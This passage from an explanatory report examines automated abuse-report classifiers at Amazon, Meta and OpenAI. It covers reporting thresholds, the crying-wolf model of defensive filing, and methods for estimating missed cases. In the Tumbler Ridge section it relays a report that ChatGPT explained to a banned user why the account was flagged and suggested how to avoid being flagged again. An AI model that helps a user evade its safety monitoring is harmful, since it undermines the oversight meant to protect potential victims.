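| Outcome | Reports |
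|---|---|
| Filed after automated scanning | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed by later human review | 4,376 |
| Retracted as false positives | 1,093,671 |

That is a precision of 0.4%, or about 250 false reports for each correct one. Yet the system rarely flagged a harmless file. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. Even if that means only two billion, the system wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. Precision was low because abuse material is so rare, as reportable complaints were in the invented example.

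People checked these matches only after Amazon had filed the reports. At Amazon Photos, the company's photo storage service, human reviewers routinely verify matches. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025. The AI scans produced 98% of the reports that Amazon and its subsidiaries filed that year, but only 17% of the confirmed reports.

A loose threshold can be reasonable if people check the matches before filing. Suppose a stricter threshold would have removed every false match but lost half of the 4,376 real ones. Without review, the loose threshold is better only if missing a real item is at least 500 times as bad as sending a false report. With review, Amazon's staff would spend time on the false matches instead of NCMEC's. At an assumed 30 seconds each, checking all the matches would take about 9,150 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people.

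A stricter threshold would not have made the reports usable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises a March letter in which NCMEC told Grassley that investigators could act on none of Amazon's AI reports, because the reports identified neither a location nor a suspect. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026) adds that, according to NCMEC, the reports lacked the file and its hash. Without those, NCMEC had no practical way to check the matches, and it learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

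Amazon's spokesperson attributed the gaps to how the company obtains its data. But by April, Amazon had found web addresses for some of the confirmed items and sent them to NCMEC, so it could have supplied at least some of the missing information. NCMEC also told Grassley that an Amazon representative had described the systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user.

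The number of reports also misled the public. The CyberTipline form has a single box for "Generative AI", which companies tick for very different things. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked. Pfefferkorn recounts that the New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and that the press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Amazon says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn blames both the design of NCMEC's form and Amazon's failure to explain its reports.

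The figure of 4,376 depends on Amazon's own review. If its reviewers were wrong about one in every 1,000 reports they retracted, they withdrew about 1,100 reports of real cases, equal to about a quarter of the number they confirmed.

### Meta's reports, from both sides

Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of the CyberTipline's total. In its March letter, NCMEC complained of "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about enticement and trafficking. It also complained of duplicates, violent content unrelated to child exploitation, and false positives from a classifier that estimates users' ages. It said Meta had failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts.

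According to the Washington Times (2026) account of the same letter, police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of information. It is unclear from the article whether those percentages refer to all reports or only to those about enticement and trafficking.

Some of the complaints were years old. According to *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026), CyberTipline director Fallon McNulty, who testified in the state's lawsuit against Meta, had told the company in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with police. About two-thirds of the task forces declined Meta's tips at the time because of their quality. Some reports involved hacked accounts but identified only the original owner, which led investigators to a dead end. Such a report can be useless even if it contains every detail NCMEC asks for.

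Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that New Mexico officials described many of the tips as "trash". Meta's head of child safety policy blamed federal law for the over-reporting, while McNulty acknowledged under cross-examination that Meta's reports had improved over the previous two years or so.

Meta (2026) replied to Grassley on 19 May, disputing parts of NCMEC's account and describing fixes for most of the problems. The disagreement over the age classifier is the hardest to settle. Meta estimates age from profile information, account activity and interactions with others, and it may report a conversation as child exploitation even when the supposed child's profile gives an adult age. NCMEC treated some of these reports as false positives. Meta said police had objected that the reports did not explain why it thought the user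 was a minor, so police could not get a judge's permission to demand records.

Both complaints could be right. If the user really is 22, the classifier has made a mistake. If she is 14 and lied about her age, the report is correct, but the police still have only a profile that gives her age as 22. Meta did not give the classifier's error rate in its reply, so the share of reports that are mistaken is unknown.

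Meta rewrote its explanation of the age estimate in March 2025. It also began to include users' profile texts and at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based reports, in case the user had mentioned an age. In December it added an annotation, "Age Assertion Discrepancy", for reports in which the classifier indicates that the user is a minor, but the user claims to be an adult and never admits to being younger in the conversation or profile. The annotation helps NCMEC route these reports but does not make the classifier more accurate.

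Meta traced a burst of duplicates in mid-2025 to an expansion of its scanning on Instagram, and the violent content to a fault in how it bundled media files. It told Grassley that it had fixed both. It had also started including the last known location in Instagram reports, as well as port numbers, which help police tell apart devices that share an internet connection. On suicidal thoughts, Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to concentrate on the most urgent cases.

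The largest effect that Meta quantified came from a software error at NCMEC. In September 2025 the two organisations introduced a separate category for reports of sexualised conversations with a child where there were no aggravating factors. NCMEC was supposed to treat these reports as informational and not send them directly to the task forces, but in January 2026 Meta discovered that NCMEC's system was sending them directly. Meta says that correcting the error cut the number of reports without abuse imagery that reached the task forces by about 45%.

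If that figure is right, NCMEC's own error caused much of the recent overload. But the category has existed only since September 2025, so the error cannot have caused the complaints made in 2023 or the poor quality of reports filed earlier in 2025.

### Which failures were over-optimisation?

A large number of bad reports alone does not establish over-optimisation. The table lists the most likely cause of each failure and the evidence that would point to over-optimisation instead.

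| Failure | Likeliest cause | Evidence that would point to over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's false matches | Threshold choice, with no review before filing | Records of staff loosening the threshold to raise a count of detections |
| Amazon's missing locations and files | Missing data | An internal goal for reports filed that rewarded speed over detail |
| Meta's duplicates and violent content | Software faults | A performance score that rose with the extra reports |
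| Low-priority reports sent to task forces | Software fault at NCMEC | None likely, because the fault arose after filing |
| Meta's disputed age estimates | Missing explanations and an unknown amount of classifier error | Test scores that rose while checks of real ages found more errors |
| Meta's surge in enticement reports | A wider legal duty and more scanning | A rise in reports with no rise in cases police could pursue |

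Amazon's case resembles proxy over-optimisation if the proxy is the number of known items missed, because Amazon reduced that number until false reports far outnumbered real ones. But it did so with a single setting that it could tighten at any time, and reviewers could still find 4,376 real items among the scanner's matches. Over-optimisation would have damaged the matching itself, and there is no evidence of that in Amazon's figures.

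The surge in Meta's reports is the best candidate for over-optimisation. In the second quarter of 2023, Meta filed 48,000 reports from Facebook and Instagram of inappropriate interactions with children. In the last quarter of 2025 it filed more than 660,000, though that figure also includes its smaller platform, Threads. Meta presents its high totals as a sign of its investment in detection, and NCMEC complains that many companies "regularly tout" theirs. A company that valued the count for its own sake might keep adding reports that police cannot use.

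Other evidence counts against that reading. Meta agreed to combine viral reports even though this reduced its total, and much of the surge followed a law that required more reporting. Comparing the number of usable cases before and after the surge would help settle the question, but neither Meta nor NCMEC gave Grassley those figures.

Much of the problem at other companies was missing data. Grindr, a dating app, included any location information in 35% of its reports in 2024 but only 4% in 2025. NCMEC initially judged more than 90% of the reports from X.AI, an AI company, to be unusable because they contained so little information about the user. X.AI then resubmitted all its past reports with fuller user details. The added details could make those reports more useful without changing what X.AI had chosen to report, which is good evidence that the classifier was not the main problem.

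### Improvement, and the cases nobody counted

In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies in his inquiry had worked with it to "significantly improve" their reporting. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports include the files and their source addresses. Meta has changed its process to ensure that the conduct it reports meets the legal threshold. It has also fixed a fault that caused around 3,900 duplicates in 2025, but these were less than 0.04% of its reports, so the fault explains very little of the burden on investigators.

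NCMEC is well placed to judge the reports because it receives them, but the committee's summary doesn't give the share of usable cases before and after the improvements. NCMEC also receives money from some of the companies it was judging, including Amazon, which has a seat on its board. Grassley credits his inquiry with the improvements, but some came earlier, in 2025, when X.AI resubmitted its reports and Meta made many of its changes.

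These figures do not measure how many reportable cases the companies missed. Amazon's scanner looks for known material, so it is not designed to find new images of abuse, and it can miss known images that someone has altered too much. Amazon's reviewers examined only the files that the scanner had flagged, so their results cannot be used to estimate its recall. If the scanner missed one item per million files, it would have missed 2,000 items across two billion files, nearly half the number of confirmed items.

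How much abuse Meta misses is equally uncertain. Facebook Messenger now encrypts chats end to end, so Meta cannot read them in transit. A fall in reports from Messenger could therefore mean that less abuse occurs there or that Meta detects less of it.

Reports from the public provide a partial check. NCMEC found that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, filed very few reports of sadistic online exploitation compared with the number the public filed about Roblox. This suggests missed cases, but the comparison doesn't show how many, because many victims never report and one incident may lead to several reports.

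Efforts to reduce useless reports can also cause new misses that go unnoticed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* (2026) lists a new reporting threshold among Roblox's planned changes, intended to reduce reports that police cannot act on. Suppose a platform files 100,000 reports, of which 20,000 are usable, then raises its threshold and files 40,000, of which 16,000 are usable. Investigators will notice that the usable share has doubled from 20% to 40%, but they will have lost 4,000 cases they could have pursued.

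## What happens when only missed reports are punished?

The right reporting threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but an institution tends to count only the harm it suffers itself. For a US bank, that is mostly the penalties for missed reports.

### The cost-based threshold

Suppose a classifier gives a case a probability *p* of being reportable. Let C_false be the cost of a false report and C_missed the cost of a missed one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Reporting the case then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and not reporting it has an expected cost of *p* × C_missed. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

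(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_missed

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

| Cost of one miss, counted in false reports | Report when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 25 | 3.8% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

If the penalty for a miss is 99 times the penalty for a false report, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. It falls towards zero as the penalty for a miss grows. At the invented complaints company, where 0.5% of complaints are reportable, a ratio of 199 gives a threshold of 0.5%. At any higher ratio, the threshold is below 0.5%, so the company would do best to report even a complaint that nobody had read.

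The formula works only if the classifier's scores are true probabilities, so that about 5% of the cases scored at 5% are reportable. Someone must also decide whose weighting of the two errors to use. Suppose investigators think a miss is ten times as bad as a false report, but a bank that fears fines treats it as 99 times as bad. The bank will report every case above 1%, while the investigators would want only those above 9.1%. By the investigators' weighting, reporting the cases between 1% and 9.1% does more harm than good.

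False reports also harm customers, in ways that don't appear in the bank's accounts. In a review of the US system, Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out that the system can affect people's access to financial services and impinge on civil liberties, often in ways that are not apparent.

### The crying-wolf model

The economist Előd Takáts studied how this pressure affects the authority that receives the reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a single transaction in five steps:

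1. The transaction is either legal or money laundering, and everyone knows how common laundering is.
2. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it gets a high or low signal of risk, which is right more often than not.
3. A bank that has monitored the transaction decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The authority learns only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate.
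5. If the authority proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for a false report.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 10% of transactions are laundering, the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, and monitoring and filing cost $100 each. The chance of laundering is then 50% after a high signal and 1 in 82, or about 1.2%, after a low one. Suppose also that, given its investigation costs, the authority's best level of effort uncovers the truth with a probability equal to the chance of laundering.

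The authority proves 45% of all laundering if the bank files only after high signals, because it concentrates on the reported transactions. If the bank files on everything, the authority can't tell the transactions apart, so it spreads its effort evenly and proves only 10%.

The fine determines which of these happens. After a low signal, the bank compares the $100 cost of filing with the fine multiplied by 1/82 (the chance of laundering) and by 1/82 again (the chance that the authority finds out). Filing is cheaper once the fine exceeds $672,400. A fine below about $107,500 is too small to keep the bank monitoring.

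| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Share of transactions reported | Share of laundering proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Does not monitor | 0% | 10% |
| $300,000 | Monitors and files after high signals | 18% | 45% |
| $1,000,000 | Monitors and files on everything | 100% | 10% |

Takáts calls this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve economists use to argue that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue. The highest fines are worse for society than no fines, because the bank spends money on monitoring and filing that gives the authority no information.

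The bank has over-optimised a proxy. Punishable misses, the proxy, fall to zero, while proven laundering, the target, falls from 45% to 10%. The bank's signal is as accurate as before, so a validation team that tested only the signal would find nothing wrong.

Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The authority investigates more thoroughly when the crime is more serious, so it is more likely to discover a missed report, and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank.

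### Evidence for crying wolf

Takáts compares trends in US fines, reports and prosecutions. FinCEN's fines for neglecting these reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

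These trends fit the model but do not prove it. They cover only a few years in one country, with no comparison group. Investigators may have moved to other work after the attacks of September 2001. The prosecution count also leaves out some successes, such as when a report helps convict a drug dealer of a drug offence more serious than laundering. Takáts calls the evidence "scattered" and presents his policies as suggestions for debate.

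Evidence from Italy is more favourable to enforcement. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed confidential data from the central bank and the anti-money-laundering authority to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure helps until it becomes excessive, but it suggests that an increase in reports after an inspection doesn't by itself show that banks are crying wolf.

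In the model, the authority also receives only a yes or a no, whereas a real report includes a written account. If banks sent a probability with each report, investigators could start with the highest, and extra reports would do less harm. This would require the probabilities to be reliable and the banks to have no reason to exaggerate them.

### Lower fines and a fee per report

The simplest remedy in the model is to reduce the fines. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which banks with good reporting records face no fines. The objection is that banks need some threat to make them monitor at all, and in practice nobody knows what level of fines works best. A regulator that cuts fines too far would get fewer reports, and the missed cases would be hard to detect.

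Takáts's other remedy is a fee for each report, which makes the bank pay for diluting the value of the others. Banks could object that the fee unfairly burdens firms that are helping the police. He answers that the authority could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee changes the incentive without raising the average bank's costs. Some banks would still pay more than they got back. A fee could also discourage a bank from filing a weak report that would have completed a pattern visible only to the authority.

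Takáts warned that technology would make crying wolf more likely by making reports cheaper to file. In the invented example, suppose an AI tool that drafts reports cuts the cost of filing from $100 to $10, while monitoring still costs $100. The bank now files on everything once the fine exceeds $67,240, but it needs a fine of about $92,750 to keep monitoring, so no fine can both keep it monitoring and stop it from filing on everything. A fee of $90 per report would restore the old incentives by bringing the cost of filing back to $100. Much cheaper monitoring would also restore them. Software may provide that too, so the overall effect of automation depends on which cost falls faster.

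### Classifiers that learn from past filings

Defensive filing also affects the data banks use to train their classifiers. A bank rarely learns whether a customer was laundering money, so developers usually treat earlier alerts and filings as labels.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts used to launder money. Its analysts have filed reports on 4,000 accounts, of which 400 were laundering and 3,600 were harmless accounts reported out of caution. A classifier that reproduced the analysts' decisions perfectly would have 100% agreement with past filings, but its precision in detecting laundering would be 10% and its recall 40%. The other 600 laundering accounts are labelled as harmless in the training data, so training teaches the classifier to ignore similar accounts.

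These labels also make the cost-based threshold unreliable. The classifier's score is the probability that an analyst would have filed, not the probability of a crime. Suppose analysts filed on half the accounts of a certain kind, one in ten of those filings was correct, and the accounts they did not file on were harmless. The classifier would score such an account at 50%, although the true probability of a crime is 5%. With a threshold of 9.1%, the bank would report the account when it should not.

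Cutting fines would not fix this quickly, because the old filings would stay in the training data. A classifier trained on them would continue to reproduce the cautious reporting from the years when fines were high.

### Thresholds set under past conditions

Even with fixed error costs and reasonable labels, a threshold can go out of date. Bhatt and Sharma measured this effect using 46,564 labelled Bitcoin transactions, each described by 165 features and dated to one of 49 time steps. For each test period, they trained a simple classifier on the previous ten steps and chose the threshold that minimised the cost of errors on those steps. They then compared that threshold's error cost in the test period with that of the best threshold in hindsight.

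| | A miss costs 10 false reports | A miss costs 25 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost with the past threshold | 202 | 360 |
| Average cost with the best threshold in hindsight | 134 | 205 |
| Extra cost over all periods | 51% | 75% |
| Average of the extra costs in each period | 97% | 123% |

The last row is higher because it gives a period with few errors as much weight as an expensive one, so the third row is the better guide to the total cost.

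Ordinary testing hid much of the problem. When Bhatt and Sharma mixed transactions from all periods at random, 82% of the riskiest 1% were illicit. When they trained on the first 34 time steps and tested on the later ones, the figure was only 43%, partly because illicit transactions were less common in later periods. A more powerful classifier did much better than the simple one on the random mix, but in the later periods their total error costs were almost the same (7,521 against 7,579, with each miss assigned a cost of 25).

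If a classifier's scores were true probabilities, the best threshold would depend only on the costs (9.1% or 3.8% here), not on how common crime was. But scores learned in one period may not match the true probabilities in the next. If the illicit share falls from 14.3% to 5.3%, as it did in these data, and nothing else changes, an account that the old classifier scores at 23% has only a 9.1% chance of being illicit. The bank would therefore need to raise its threshold on the old scores from 9.1% to 23%.

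The real changes must have involved more than prevalence, because the thresholds that Bhatt and Sharma fitted to each training period tended to be lower when illicit transactions were rarer. Resetting the threshold on the latest two to seven steps did not close the gap either. Short periods had too little data and made the results worse, and longer ones barely helped.

These figures come from one data set and exclude transactions without a clear label, which a working system would also have to score. The weights of 10 and 25 are illustrative, not estimates of the actual cost of a miss. The size of the extra cost may therefore be different at an ordinary bank.

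### The Tumbler Ridge case

Companies that run AI chatbots face different incentives when a user seems likely to hurt someone. Telling the police can anger users who expect privacy, and the law may not punish a company for failing to report. The cost-based formula predicts that these companies will set a high threshold for reporting and so miss more cases.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five students and an educator at a school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers had then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and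 whether to refer the account to the police. The company found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

The software therefore flagged the first account, and people decided not to call the police. OpenAI describes the same division of work in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. Staff escalate the most serious cases for deeper investigation, with help from mental health and behavioural experts, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

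Human review is hard to avoid at this scale. Suppose a chatbot has 300 million users and 30 of them are planning an attack. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99.99% would flag 27 attackers and about 30,000 harmless people. Police could not investigate them all, and most would only have written a violent story or asked about the news.

The software may have failed with the second account, however. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes a Mother Jones investigation which found that ChatGPT had explained why the first account was flagged and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. If so, ChatGPT helped the attacker adapt to the classifier,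 which is an example of adversarial divergence. The magazine's reporter said OpenAI had not answered when he asked whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, victims' families and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. Survivors allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026). British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The province also claims that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. No court had tested these claims when the province sued in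 September. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts. In a motion to dismiss that became public in December, it argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes OpenAI denying that it has the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The company also said ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier written that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

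By February, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will make a referral, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it found that account today. This is good evidence that the first account went unreported because of the referral policy, not the classifier. It doesn't show that the old threshold was unreasonable. That depends on how many similar accounts the reviewers had cleared and how many of those users went on to hurt someone.

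A lower reporting threshold also has drawbacks. When OpenAI disclosed that it might report users who posed "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", many people were furious, according to Al-Sibai of the news site Futurism. A referral can have serious consequences before anyone has proved a crime. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

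In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said these were helping to disrupt violent plots. For comparison, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of the year, for child-abuse cases it must report by law. Rijo points out that the announcement included no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. The referrals could mean that OpenAI now catches cases it would once have missed, that it sends police more false alarms, or both.

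OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain. A count of referrals alone would again leave out the accounts that reviewers examined and decided not to report, as they did in June 2025.

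## How can error rates be measured when few cases have a true label?

A company that checks only the cases it reported can measure its precision but not its recall. At the invented complaints company, reviewers who examine all 14,450 reports can confirm the precision of 31%, but they learn nothing about the 985,550 unreported complaints. If they calculated recall from only the complaints they had labelled, it would be 100%, because the classifier caught every reportable complaint they know about.

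Medical researchers call this verification bias. For example, if doctors order a biopsy only for patients with a positive scan, the data leave out the cancers that the scan missed. Machine learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for the wider problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labelling more reports does not help to limit how many reportable complaints a classifier may have missed. Two companies could have the same complaints, the same classifier and the same labels on their reports, yet none of the unreported complaints is reportable at the first company and all of them are at the second. Reviewers who look only at reports have the same evidence at both, so any method that gives a valid upper limit on misses at the second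 company must give the same limit, the whole unreported pool, at the first. A company can justify a smaller upper limit from these labels only by assuming something about the complaints nobody has read, such as that reportable ones become steadily rarer as the classifier's score falls.

### Sampling the unreported cases

The company therefore has to label some unreported complaints. Suppose it draws 3,000 of them at random and experts find none reportable. By the rule of three, if *n* random cases contain no events, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 0.1%, because a pool with a higher rate would produce a sample with no reportable complaints less than 5% of the time. So, with 95% confidence, the company missed at most about 985 complaints, and its recall is at least 4,500 / (4,500 + 985), or 82%.

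However, a sample with no missed complaints would be lucky. The company actually missed 500, so 3,000 draws will contain 1.5 of them on average. The table shows the three most likely results.

| Reportable complaints found in the sample | Chance of this result | Upper limit on misses (95% confidence) | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 985 | 82% |
| 1 | 33% | 1,560 | 74% |
| 2 | 25% | 2,070 | 68% |

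The true recall is 90% in every row. To guarantee a recall of even 85%, the company would typically have to label about 28,000 unreported complaints, of which around 14 would be reportable. At three minutes each, labelling them would take 1,400 hours of expert time.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that there is a limit to how much a better method can reduce this work. Suppose the company wants to rule out 500 or more misses, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. If there are no misses, a simple random sample of about 5,900 complaints is enough. Any method that has a 95% chance of ruling out 500 or more misses when there are none needs at least 1,770 labels from the unreported pool on average, even if it uses the labels so far to choose each complaint.

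The company can greatly improve its estimate, as opposed to its guarantee, by using stratified sampling to sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 20,000 of the unreported complaints have scores just below the threshold and contain 450 of the 500 misses, while the other 965,550 contain 50. The company labels 1,000 from the first group and 2,000 from the second, then scales each result up to the size of its group. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 405, for a simple sample of 3,000, to about 180. A simple sample would need about 15,000 complaints to do as well.

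The guarantee gets worse, though. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a bound for stratified samples that adds up a separate upper limit for each group. The 2,000 labels from the low-scoring group will probably contain no reportable complaints, but that group is so large that its upper limit would still be about 1,780 misses. The estimate also varies more than its standard error suggests. About one time in ten, the low-scoring sample would include a real miss, which alone would add 483 to the estimate. A company should therefore publish both the estimate and the upper limit. It should also keep the low-scoring group in the sample, because the classifier's worst misses may be cases it scores very low.

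So far the company has known its 4,500 correct reports exactly. If it cannot review every report, it can label a sample from both the flagged and unflagged pools. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example in which a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Experts label 500 flagged sentences, of which 100 are relevant, and 300 unflagged ones, of which none is. From these samples, the flagged pool is estimated to contain at least 4,983 relevant sentences and the unflagged pool at most 853, so recall is at least 85.3% with 95% confidence. A single relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the limit on misses to 1,287 and cut the guaranteed recall to 79%. Eight hundred labels are enough for this guarantee because a fifth of the flagged sentences in the sample were relevant. Reportable complaints are much rarer, so a similar guarantee would need more labels. The guarantee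 also requires that nobody used these labels to tune the filter, for the same reason that a team cannot keep reusing a held-out set.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have faced the same problem for years in large lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over every relevant document among millions, and software chooses which ones people will read. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of what the software left out, as the complaints company did.

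Low elusion does not necessarily mean high recall. The complaints classifier's elusion of 0.05% looks excellent, but so would the 0.5% elusion of a program that never reported anything, because only 0.5% of complaints are reportable. Elusion is informative only when the company multiplies it by the number of unreported complaints, to estimate how many reportable cases it missed, and compares the result with the number it found.

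The usual sample sizes also come from a calculation that does not suit rare cases. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents to the use of that number to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. For the complaints company, two points of elusion is 19,711 complaints, nearly four times the total number that are reportable. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than promoters of these samples imply. A random sample of 2,400 from all the complaints would contain only about 12 reportable ones. With a true recall of 90%, an estimate from 12 cases has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way.

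Lewis and colleagues show that when a legal review team checks its sample repeatedly and stops as soon as its estimated recall is high enough, the true recall is on average lower than the estimate. In their simplest case, a team that aims for 50% recall and checks against ten relevant documents will stop at a true recall of about 45%.

### Working back from the flag rate

Another approach starts from a number that costs nothing to collect, the share of all cases that the classifier flags. That share mixes correct reports with false ones:

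flag rate = *p r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)

where *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, as before. Solving for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

*p* = (flag rate + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

The complaints classifier flags 1.445% of complaints, and has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Without anyone reading the complaints, the formula gives a true prevalence of (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.00445 / 0.89, or 0.5%.

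The catch is that somebody has to know the specificity almost perfectly.

| Specificity the company believes | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.06% |
| 99.0% | 0.50% |
| 99.1% | 0.61% |
| 99.5% | 1.06% |

An error of half a percentage point in specificity either doubles the estimated prevalence or makes it negative. Two-thirds of the flags are false, so a small change in the assumed number of false flags causes a large change in the estimated number of true ones. If the company measured specificity on 1,000 harmless complaints, its 95% interval would run from about 98.4% to 99.6%, which is wider than the range in the table. To estimate prevalence to within 0.1 percentage points, it would need nearly 50,000 harmless complaints labelled by experts. An error in recall matters much less. If the company assumed a recall of 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate prevalence at 0.56%.

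*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to LLM judges. Users of such judges usually report the share of outputs the judge approved as if it were the share that are good. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that approves 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. Its approval rate overstates quality when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and understates it when more are. They ran 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 judged answers and 200 with human labels. The usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value. Their corrected interval, which allows for uncertainty in both the score and the judge's error rates, contained it about 95% of the time.

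On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two AI answers, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The alternative is to average the human labels and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which using the judge improves on that average. None of the seven judges they tested met these conditions on this benchmark, though one did on an easier task. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad cases must be right more than 85% of the time even when half the cases are good, which is the most favourable mix. When only 0.5% of cases are positive, as with the complaints, a judge that is right 99% of the time still does worse than the human labels alone.

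### Combining many machine labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the same ingredients in a different way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average machine label over a large set of cases and then subtract the machine's average error, which they measure on a small random sample that also has expert labels:

estimate = average machine label − average of (machine label − expert label)

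The second term is called the rectifier. The result is unbiased however inaccurate the machine is, as long as the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the rest and were not used to train the machine. An accurate machine makes the confidence interval narrower, because its differences from the experts' labels vary less than the labels themselves.

Suppose an LLM judge marks draft reports as usable or not. 60% of the drafts are actually usable, and the judge approves 95% of those and 15% of the rest, so it approves 63% in all. Estimating the usable share from 200 expert labels alone would give a margin of error of about 7 points. Combining the same labels with the judge's verdicts on many thousands of drafts reduces the margin to about 4 points, which would take 540 expert labels without the judge.

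With rare cases, the method can produce a wider interval than the labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) points out that this can happen when the machine's predictions are inaccurate, and adds a weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on them. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased, and that with a suitable λ it is never less precise than the expert labels alone.

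In the complaints classifier example, suppose experts label 10,000 complaints drawn at random from the full million so that the company can estimate the prevalence, which is actually 0.5%.

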